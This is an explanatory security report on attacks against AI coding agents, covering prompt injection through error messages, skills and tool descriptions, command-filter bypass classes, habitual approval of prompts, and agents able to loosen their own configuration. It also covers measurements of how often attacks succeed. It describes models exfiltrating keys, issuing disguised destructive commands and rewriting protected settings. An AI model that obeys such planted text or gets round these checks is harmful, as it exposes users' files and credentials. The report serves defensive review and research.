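In a December 2026 case, the injected text came from a company that the developer was already paying for a service. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer's agent was making routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when some of the replies came back as errors containing 7,153 bytes of text. The text included a request for the computer's login name, the address of the project's repository, the agent's own instructions and the tools it could use. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop.

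The developer sent nothing back, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had complied. The developer's checks suggested that the text came from Alibaba's own servers, and the connection had a valid security certificate. A rule limiting the agent to trusted, encrypted services would therefore have let the text through. This is a good reason to include error messages in the test inputs.

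Google and Khodayari et al. counted text on web pages, and neither observed an agent completing a harmful tool call on a victim's machine. MITRE classes data theft through an agent's tools as "realized", meaning attackers have used it outside a laboratory, but its summary doesn't identify a case. Successful attacks are harder to count than attempts because evidence of a completed call is usually in the victim's private logs, while anyone can search public web pages for planted instructions.

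## Reviewing command filters and approval prompts

Many agents check shell commands before running them, because the model will follow some injected instructions. A command filter allows or blocks a command based on its text, and an approval prompt leaves the decision to a person. Both checks rely on the command's text, but the harm depends on what the computer does when it runs the command.

### How a command filter decides

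The filter identifies the program named in the line the model has written, then checks the program and its arguments against a set of rules. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the three lists that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use for this. A denylist holds commands the agent must never run, and it overrides the other lists. An allowlist holds commands that run without a prompt. Everything else goes to the user or, in some agents, to a second model for approval.

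If the filter allows the line, the shell parses it again by its own rules. Before starting a program, it removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any command nested inside another. The program that starts may therefore have a name the filter never checked. Other mismatches arise because one program can do the work of another.

| Mismatch | What the filter sees | What the computer does |
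|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Text that matches no rule | The shell turns it into a command that would have matched |
| Nesting | A harmless outer command | The shell also runs the command inside it |
| Hand-off | Several harmless programs in a row | The last program executes whatever the others produce |
| Dispatch | A permitted program | That program starts a different one |
| Options | A permitted program | An option makes it delete or overwrite files |
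| Substitution | A program on no list | It has the same effect as a forbidden one |

A filter that imitates the shell more closely can catch rewriting, nesting and hand-offs. Even perfect parsing would not eliminate dispatch, options and substitution, because these depend on what each program can do.

OpenClaw's developers fixed three such bypasses between 22 and 24 February 2026. In the first, the filter and the shell interpreted a line break inside quotation marks differently, so the filter missed a nested command. The second bypass used a program that bundles many utilities, including a shell. If the operator chose "always allow" for one command that used the bundled shell, OpenClaw stored the location of the whole bundle, and any later command could run through it without a prompt. In the third, the filter blocked an option by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened form.

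Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify it. The bundle needed a new module because the developers had written the old code for a short list of known programs that start other programs. The researchers recommend interpreting commands as the shell would and refusing any that the filter can't interpret. A longer list of forbidden text would still rely on the same assumption.

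### How incomplete denylists are

Chen and Lin tested whether 1,709 denylists from public GitHub projects missed commands equivalent to the ones they blocked. They had a model propose such commands, then ran each one in a sandbox to check its effect on a test file. The test covered seven file operations, including reading, writing and deleting. Depending on the operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the denylists that blocked some ways of performing it missed at least one other. Blocking file reading completely would have taken 217 more entries on average.

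The ordinary documentation for most of the missed commands described the operation, but whoever wrote the lists either didn't know the program or, probably, left it off because it had other uses.

The study treats a list that blocks one way of deleting files as an attempt to block every way. Some developers may only have wanted to prevent a common accident, which a short list can do reasonably well. Such a list is much weaker against an attacker, who can often read it because projects publish it with their code.

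### The GuardFall survey

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, reports tests of the command filters in open-source agents. The security company first found a way around the filter in Hermes Agent, which compared commands with 30 forbidden patterns. It then examined ten other popular agents. For each one, the researchers recorded the code version, located any filter and tested it directly. They used 13 to 23 cases for the filters they scored in the main comparison. Where they found a weakness, they tried a complete attack on a Mac, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and a marker file to show whether the command had run. The injected text came from sources such as README files, build files and replies from tool servers.

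| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter compares patterns with the raw text | Hermes Agent, OpenCode, Goose | All five classes of bypass worked on Hermes Agent; 16 of 16 cases passed OpenCode's filter and 22 of 23 passed Goose's |
| Filter first splits the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | 2 of 13 cases passed Cline's filter and 4 of 18 passed Roo Code's |
| No filter by default; a person approves | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once commands ran automatically |
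| Container by default | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Host protected until the user chose local mode |
| Five-step filter | Continue | None of 21 cases ran without permission |

The headline result, that ten of eleven agents were affected, therefore combines different problems. Five agents had filters that failed, three had no filter, and two protected the host unless the user turned off the container.

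A complete attack also needed a model that would issue the command and a setting that let commands run on the host without a person's approval. The model refused direct requests to run a destructive command but often issued the same command when it looked like part of a routine build. The survey is good evidence that these filters fail, but it does not report how often attacks succeed against ordinary users.

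Neither Adversa AI's report nor SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* includes a reply from the agents' maintainers. OpenClaw, which was not in the survey, describes command approvals as "guardrails for operator intent" and recommends sandboxing and host isolation where a strong boundary is necessary. That description also fairly captures what most filters can do, though users who switch off prompts because a filter is running may not know about this limit.

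### What Continue did differently

Continue, an open-source coding assistant, checks each command in five steps:

1. It splits the line into words as the shell would, which removes misleading quotation marks.
2. If a word contains a variable, it asks the user, because the final text may differ.
3. It extracts any nested command and checks that too. The whole line can't receive a more lenient verdict than the command inside it.
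4. If one program passes its output to a shell or another interpreter, it asks the user.
5. It refuses commands on a list of clearly destructive ones, whatever permissions the user has set.

Continue prompts for approval when it can't predict what the shell will do, while a pattern filter allows any line that matches none of its patterns. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce Continue's design in two days.

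In its default mode, Continue refused or asked for approval to run all 24 commands in the live test. For many of them it only asked, so "blocked every tested bypass" slightly overstates the result. When the researchers used the command-line version with automatic approval, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and Continue reliably stopped only the six on its refusal list. The design also leaves out some nested commands inside quotation marks and many destructive options.

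Adversa AI writes that the operator's prompt "is not your defense", which is hard to reconcile with its praise for a filter that sends doubtful commands to the operator. Continue's cautious filtering also produces several prompts per session for harmless commands, and these interruptions are one reason people turn on automatic approval.

### Alternatives to judging the text

An agent can run programs without a shell. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw could start allowlisted programs directly, with the program's name and each argument in separate fields. Quotation marks and variables would then be ordinary characters, and no shell could rewrite the command. This works only if the chosen program isn't itself a shell or interpreter. It also makes chaining programs together less convenient.

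Reviewers still need to check the arguments passed to approved programs. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) warns that these programs often accept options an attacker can misuse. Blocking all options would break the programs, and filtering them requires someone to understand every option each program accepts.

A purpose-built tool gives the model fewer choices than a shell does. A test tool, for example, could always start the same program in the same folder and accept only the name of a test. A reviewer then has to examine only that one field instead of arbitrary shell commands. But an agent or a stranger who can edit the project can change what the tests do. In one of Adversa AI's attacks, the agent issued a normal test command, and the attacker's build file contained the harmful step.

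The operating system can limit what a command does, however the command is worded. If the agent's account can't write outside the project folder, an attempt to do so fails whichever program makes it. Adversa AI had SWE-agent run a command to delete everything inside its container, and a marker file on the host was unchanged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. The operating system also can't determine whether the user wanted a change inside the permitted folder.

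These methods work best together. Operating-system limits should form the security boundary, purpose-built tools can handle frequent tasks, and a filter can catch accidents and reduce the number of prompts. An operator who has only a filter should assume that a determined attacker can get past it.

### What the person sees and what runs

An approval prompt usually shows a command, but the user needs to know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, sometimes because it named a script without showing its code.

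A readable command can still be ambiguous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes tests with pairs of workspaces in which the user's request and the agent's command were identical, but one workspace contained a dangerous tool and the other a harmless one. Models that judged only the text blocked the command in both. Giving them the command's observed effects reduced both the harm and the number of safe commands they blocked. A person who sees only the text has no better way to tell the two cases apart.

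A tool can also show effects by letting the user inspect and reverse them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proposed file system that stages an agent's changes and keeps snapshots for correcting mistakes. It would cover only changes to files.

The approved action may also differ from the one that runs. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to local files named in the command. According to its documentation, this does not cover every way an interpreter can load other code. After a person approves a script, someone might change a second file that the script uses. To test this, a reviewer can request approval for a harmless script that uses a second file, change that file before approving, and see whether the new code runs.

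Saved approvals cause a similar problem over a longer period. The prompt shows one command, but "always allow" may store permission for a whole program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed a programming-language interpreter, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. The reviewer should therefore read the saved rule as well as the prompt.

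### Habitual approval

Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more telling. While working on coding tasks, the testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

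Anthropic used the study to promote auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and the user sees far fewer prompts. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that they did not read every prompt with equal care.

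People did much better in an experiment with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved each action separately let through about 40 percent of the unrequested ones, and automated review did no better. The actions were familiar ones, such as spending money and sending messages, which may be easier to judge than shell commands. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that prompts are more useful when they are few and easy to understand.

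Yan's third group set rules in advance and did worse, letting through about 60 percent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 at the prompt.

Habit also affects more detailed reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Code review is a different task from approving commands, but the finding makes it less likely that people approve out of habit only because prompts are brief.

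### When a prompt is still worth having

Sometimes only the user knows whether an action is right. Deleting a folder may be what one user wants but a disaster for another, and the original request may not make clear which. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make this argument in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Like HiddenLayer, they also warn that an injection can fool a model acting as judge. They found approval prompts in 15 of 21 production systems in April 2026.

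They also argued for human approval by pointing out that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Claude Code's auto mode weakened that argument when it became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. But auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

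Users seem to give some requests more attention than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

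Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can correct a long task going in the wrong direction, but it is little help against a harmful command that finishes in a fraction of a second.

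Prompts are best used for rare actions that the user can't reverse and can understand from the screen, such as sending a message to a new recipient. The prompt should show the recipient and the full content. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users refuse either a single action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that can't delete a file with one command may try another.

### When the agent can change its own rules

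Filters and prompts are useful only while their settings stay in place. OpenClaw gives its agent a tool that can edit the gateway's configuration. The developers kept a list of settings the model was not allowed to change, but they maintained it by hand, and it fell behind as the program gained new settings.

GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr. A manipulated model with access to the tool could change unlisted settings, including some that controlled command execution, network behaviour and the forwarding of credentials. An injected instruction could therefore have led the model to loosen a restriction and then take an action it had blocked. The changes survived a restart, so the agent could have stayed exposed after the operator closed the conversation.

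Only the owner's sessions could use the tool, but that restriction does not stop indirect injection. OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw high severity. They usually close reports that show only prompt injection, but this flaw let the model cross a boundary that the software was supposed to enforce.

Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with a short allowlist. The agent can now use the tool to change a few model and prompt settings and the rules for when it responds to mentions. The program rejects every other change, so a new setting is protected even if the developers forget about it.

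A reviewer should check for other ways to change the same settings, such as an unrestricted shell or file tool. Downloaded projects can also contain settings. Adversa AI found that a repository could include an Aider configuration file that turned on automatic testing and specified the command to run. Aider then ran that command after the first edit the user accepted.

The reviewer tests the restriction by asking the agent on a test installation to change each protected setting, first through its configuration tool and then through its file tool and shell. Comparing the configuration before and after shows whether any attempt worked. The reviewer needs to repeat the test after updates, because the OpenClaw flaw appeared as the software grew.

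### Review questions

The reviewer can answer most of these questions with the harmless marker actions used in injection tests. Each test should run once with normal approval prompts and once with automatic approval, because Continue's results differed so much between the two.

| Control | Question | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Command filter | Does it ask or refuse when it can't interpret a command? | A marker appears after a command the rules should have stopped |
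| Saved approval | Does it cover one command or a whole program? | A command the operator has never seen runs without a prompt |
| Purpose-built tool | Can the model choose the program, its options or the code it runs? | The tool starts an unexpected program |
| Operating-system limit | Does it apply to every program the agent starts? | A marker appears outside the permitted folder |
| Approval prompt | Does it show the effects, and does a later change cancel the approval? | The process log shows code the person did not approve |
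| Human attention | Does the person refuse a harmless request that has nothing to do with the task? | The person approves it |
| Automatic approval | Which refusals still apply when prompts are off? | A command that should always be blocked runs |
| Protected settings | Can the agent change them by any route? | The configuration differs after a session in which the operator changed nothing |

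## Vetting skills, plugins and tool servers

Command filters and approval prompts apply to the agent's actions. Operators can also change the agent's instructions by installing extensions that other people wrote. These extensions include skills; plugins, which add code to the agent program and may include skills; and tool servers, which are separate programs, often on someone else's computer, that offer tools for the agent to call.

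### Why a text file can be as dangerous as a program

When an agent uses a skill, the runtime copies the skill's main file, SKILL.md, into the context window. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw does this without separating the operator's text from text written by strangers. The model therefore treats a downloaded skill as if it had the operator's authority.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. A scanner looking for malicious code would find none, because the agent uploads the file with its own tools.

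Real attacks use the same method. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 flaws in 157 malicious skills, with 84.2 percent in SKILL.md files and 8.5 percent in executable code. Many of the SKILL.md passages were instructions for the agent to download and run a script, so the attacks often still involved conventional malware, stored elsewhere.

Scanners do much better when a language model reads the text. Yang and colleagues tested Cisco's skill-scanner on a set of malicious skills written mostly in ordinary language. It detected 7.5 percent of them with fixed rules alone and 96.8 percent with a model added. NVIDIA's skillspector improved less, from 11.8 to 64.5 percent with the same model.

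### The "yahoofinance" skill

The fake finance tool mentioned earlier among OpenClaw's public bug reports shows how an attack can avoid the agent's controls altogether. Suwansathit and colleagues traced it through these stages:

1. Someone published the skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry. OpenClaw installed such skills without checking a signature or comparing the files with a known fingerprint.
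2. The skill's text stated that a helper program was necessary, and gave it a name resembling OpenClaw's own. This prerequisite was false, and the skill contained no finance functions at all.
3. The agent loaded the text and relayed the installation instructions to the user.
4. The user, trusting the agent, ran a downloaded program on Windows or pasted a command into a terminal on a Mac. The Mac command fetched a second script from the attacker's server.
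5. The attacker's code ran under the user's own account.

OpenClaw's command rules did not apply to the last two stages because a person started the program. A sandbox around the agent would not have contained the program either. Scanning the skill's folder would have found no program, and the Windows download appeared to be encrypted. When an agent asks its user to install something, the user should find out which skill the request came from and, if the program is needed, get it from its developer's site.

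### Popularity is easy to fake

In January 2026, security researchers put a poisoned skill on the same registry to show what an attacker could do. According to MITRE, a prompt hidden in the skill led to code running on users' machines. The researchers also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface, and the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A skill can easily look popular, so the download count doesn't mean that 4,000 people ran this one.

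The same month, Cisco tested a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?", and its scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill contained instructions for the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and silently send data to a server that the skill's author controlled. Someone had artificially pushed the skill to the top of the registry's rankings.

User reviews are rarely available as a substitute. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86 percent of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June had neither a star nor a comment.

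### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates range from less than a tenth of one percent to almost half. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk produced two of the figures from one set of skills. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), they found that 13.4 percent triggered at least one critical warning, but they had confirmed malicious content in only 76. They hadn't had time to check every warning, so the true number of malicious skills was probably higher.

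In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected the warnings that registries displayed. Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills in containers with fake credentials, then had two people review those that misbehaved. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a new detector, whose developers checked its warnings by hand. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates skills that hide an attack behind an innocent purpose from openly dangerous tools, such as those for security testing.

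| Source | Skills examined | What was counted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's listings, March 2026 | Warnings from the registry's scanners | 46.8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical warning | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious content confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Warnings confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
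| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour observed and reviewed | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Confirmed attacks with an innocent cover story | 0.06% |

Even careful reviewers disagree about what "malicious" means. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious, and required evidence that a skill's author meant to compromise the user. They confirmed 95 as malicious, classed 34 as benign and judged the other 28 risky or uncertain. Liu and colleagues took the registries' removal of all 157 as independent support for their labels, but a registry may also remove a skill as a precaution.

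Copies also inflate counts of malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 703 samples from ClawHub labelled malicious. Yang and colleagues found only 193 distinct skills among them and confirmed 148 as malicious. In Liu's collection, a single attacker who imitated well-known brands produced 54.1 percent of the malicious skills.

The percentage of malicious skills also depends on the size of the registry at the time. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a statement by Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20 percent of ClawHub. That share fits the registry in early February, when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted about 4,000 skills. By 9 March ClawHub had 18,412 skills, of which 800 would be about 4 percent.

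Holzbauer and colleagues argue that scanners greatly overstate the danger because they examine skills in isolation. When they compared 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and repository with the surrounding GitHub project, only 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious. This is strong evidence of false alarms, although an attacker who controls a repository could pass this comparison by writing documentation that matches a malicious skill.

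Counts based on observed behaviour can be too low. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds. They reviewed a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 percent of that sample were attacks that needed several sessions. If the sample was typical, they missed about 80 malicious skills.

Confirmed attacks therefore seem to make up well under one percent of the largest collections, though the share was higher on ClawHub in early 2026. An individual user's risk may be quite different, because users don't choose skills at random and attackers imitate the ones people want.

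Two of these collections appeared in June 2026 and show what attackers were doing by then. Of the 82 disguised skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 34 were malicious installers. Another of the 82 posed as a stock-analysis tool but sent every request through the attacker's relay server, exposing the user's queries and any login tokens in them. *MalSkillBench* describes a project-setup skill that made every later agent session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

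### Tool servers and changing descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tool servers. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a schema for its arguments and a description in ordinary language. The runtime adds the descriptions to the context window to help the model choose a tool, so a server can inject instructions before the agent calls any tool.

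In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also included an instruction for the model to read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool in an extra field. Cursor, a coding assistant, followed the instruction. Its approval prompt showed a simplified view of the call, so a user could approve the addition without noticing that the key was included.

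In a second demonstration, a server offered a harmless tool that returned a random fact. Once the user had approved it, the server replaced the tool's description with one containing instructions about a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through that tool. The model never had to call the malicious tool, because its description was already in the context window.

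An agent can catch silent changes to a tool's description or schema by storing a fingerprint of the approved versions and asking for approval again if either changes. The fingerprint doesn't cover the server's behaviour, so a remote server can keep the same description but start returning injected text or sending data somewhere new, and the operator can't pin it to an earlier version. If the server's code is public, the operator can avoid this problem by running a reviewed copy locally.

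### The OpenCode sign-in flaw

A malicious server may be able to attack without using the model. In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in how OpenCode, the coding agent with the open local server described earlier, signed in to remote MCP servers. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains the steps of the attack.

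When the developer starts the sign-in, the server supplies the address of a login page. On Windows, OpenCode passed that address to a helper package that opens web pages. The helper put the address into a PowerShell command without escaping special characters, so PowerShell could treat part of the address as a command and run it with the developer's privileges. Checking that the address began with HTTPS did not prevent the attack, which worked with an ordinary HTTPS address. The Windows Subsystem for Linux was also affected, but macOS and ordinary Linux were not, because OpenCode opened the browser there without a shell.

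The attacker had to control a server the developer had already added, and the developer had to begin signing in. Pillar nevertheless proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The server could have been legitimate when the developer added it and come under an attacker's control later.

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33. The company told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, according to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). Anomaly published no advisory and requested no CVE, so vulnerability scanners won't identify the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, and users have to check the version number themselves.

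Anomaly's position is reasonable for the tools a server offers, since users who connect to a server choose to rely on them, but it is much less convincing for this sign-in bug. Someone who starts a sign-in has agreed to open a web page, and OpenCode's own code turned the address into a command. Developers also had earlier warnings. An almost identical bug in the program mcp-remote received a CVE in July 2025, and two months later Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) described how malicious servers could run code through authentication flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

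### What registry scans can establish

ClawHub puts new skills through several scanners before listing them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, while a skillspector warning often means that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that it is abusive.

Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. All three flagged the same skill in only 446 cases. In a hand-checked sample, the scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that reviewers thought a person should examine. The reviewers also thought a person should examine about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged, though their standard covered more than malice.

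Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's own rule-based detector never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 7.4 percent of the malicious ones. The best overall was skill-vetter, a community-made detector that no registry in the study used. With its best model, it caught 93.0 percent of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3 percent of the benign ones.

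Even with those error rates, most warnings would be false alarms when almost all skills are harmless. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 16 are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed. A detector as accurate as skill-vetter would catch about 15 of the 16 and wrongly block about 630 harmless skills, so roughly one warning in 43 would be correct. People who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

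Many false alarms came from normal use of credentials. For example, one detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it. Several detectors found harmful behaviour but rated it too low or classified it as harmless, which accounted for many of the misses, so an operator should read the findings in a scan report as well as the verdict.

A scan also covers only the files that existed when it ran. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that regularly fetched new instructions from the network's website. Whoever ran the site could have changed how every agent using the skill behaved without changing the files a registry had scanned.

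### What signatures, pins and permission lists can establish

A digital signature can show that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since signing, but the author may be dishonest or someone may have stolen the key. ClawHub's signing step was still a proposal in June 2026.

Signatures would help most where a registry only links to code stored elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations. An agent that required the original author's signature would reject the attacker's replacement code.

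Pinning an extension means specifying the exact version to install, usually by its commit hash, an identifier that the version-control system Git calculates from the contents. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes how this failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. In one variant, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could use the approved hash as a branch name, and the agent would install that branch's contents instead. If automatic updates were on, the attack required no action from the user.

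*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists the flaw as fixed in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix and Gemini CLI was not going to get one. AIR Security sells a competing marketplace, but the flaw is easy to understand. Reviewers can look for similar flaws by comparing the installed files with the copy they approved.

A permission manifest lists what an extension may do, such as read files or use the network. Few skills have a useful one. Xiong and Zhang's detector found 153,986 signs that ClawHub skills used some privilege. Only 450 came from fields where the author had declared the privilege, and the rest came from patterns in the text. Even a complete manifest protects users only if the runtime enforces it. Enforcement can stop a skill from using the network without permission, but it can't distinguish a mail skill that uses its network access to fetch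 messages from one that uses it to steal them.

### Reviewing an extension before installation

The following procedure works for skills, plugins and tool servers, although the operator of a remote server may not let anyone read its code.

1. Decide whether the agent needs the extension. Its existing tools may be enough, or the operator may be able to write a short skill instead.
2. Identify the author. It is safer to follow a link from the official site of the product or service than to search a registry by name. A recent change of owner is a reason to wait.
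3. Read all the text, including tool descriptions and any documents the main file refers to. A plain-text editor shows comments that a formatted page hides, and a search for invisible characters can reveal the rest. Requests for secrecy, unexplained prerequisites and instructions to edit the agent's memory or settings are reasons to reject the extension.
4. Read every script and configuration file, and list the other packages they install. If the operator can't understand a file, someone who can should review it before installation.
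5. List every network destination, what data goes there and what comes back. An extension that downloads its own instructions or code should fail, because nobody can review what it will download next month.
6. Save the reviewed copy, record its fingerprint and install that copy with automatic updates off. For a remote server, save the tool descriptions and schemas.
7. Try the extension on an isolated machine with fake credentials. The trial should include several sessions and a restart, since some attacks wait. Afterwards, compare the network log with the list of destinations and look for changes to instruction files, memory and startup settings.
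8. Review each update by comparing it with the saved copy, then repeat the trial. A change that adds a destination, a script or a new permission needs the same scrutiny as a new extension. When removing an extension, the operator should also delete anything it added to memory or to the agent's startup settings, or the agent may keep following its instructions.

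## Measuring how often attacks succeed

One successful injection shows that an attack is possible, but an operator needs to know how often attacks succeed to compare two agents or find out whether changing the settings helped. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a planted email gets an agent to forward a private file in 6 of 40 attempts, the rate is 15 percent.

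### What goes into the rate

Testers first have to define success. *LivePI* (2026), a set of injection tests run on OpenClaw, counts an attempt as successful only if the planted text changed what the agent did and the attacker's goal was met. The first condition keeps the agent's own mistakes out of the count.

A stricter definition of success gives a lower rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts but met both conditions in only 8.5 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to an operator worried about stolen files, because a theft does the same damage whether or not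 the agent discloses it.

The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts, the lowest rate in the competition, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. The scenario rate is higher because it reflects what a large group achieved by persisting, rather than the result of a typical attempt.

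Many tests begin after the agent has already opened the planted text. Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that the agent must first retrieve that text, and ordinary searches rarely return it unless the attacker has prepared it for them. If an agent retrieves a planted page in one task out of ten and then obeys it half the time, the attack succeeds in 5 percent of tasks, but a test that gives the agent the page would measure 50 percent.

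A published rate therefore needs several other details.

| Detail | Why the rate depends on it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Models differ widely in how often they obey planted text |
| Agent version | An update can add a check or a new way in |
| Permissions | Without a shell or an equivalent tool, an agent can't run an attacker's command |
| Attacker's goal and the evidence of success | Listing files is easier to achieve than stealing them |
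| Number of cases and of repeats | Ten runs of one email test only that email |
| Success at the legitimate task | An agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero |

### OpenClaw and five variants

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 205 attack cases run on OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. The cases fall into 13 categories of 10 to 29 each. The researchers ran each case about once per setup and tested OpenClaw with two models.

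The table below adds up the successes in each category. The last column leaves out reconnaissance and discovery, the categories for gathering information about a computer or network.

| Program | Model | Successes in all 205 cases | Successes in the other 162 cases |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) | 75 (46.3%) |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) | 67 (41.4%) |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) | 50 (30.9%) |
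| ArkClaw | Not named | 61 (29.8%) | 32 (19.8%) |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | 24 (14.8%) |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | 14 (8.6%) |
| MaxClaw | Not named | 33 (16.1%) | 12 (7.4%) |

The last column is useful because many "successful attacks" in the two omitted categories were commands an administrator might routinely run, such as listing network connections. Without those categories, OpenClaw's rate with GPT-5.4 mini falls by more than half, but the order of the seven setups stays the same.

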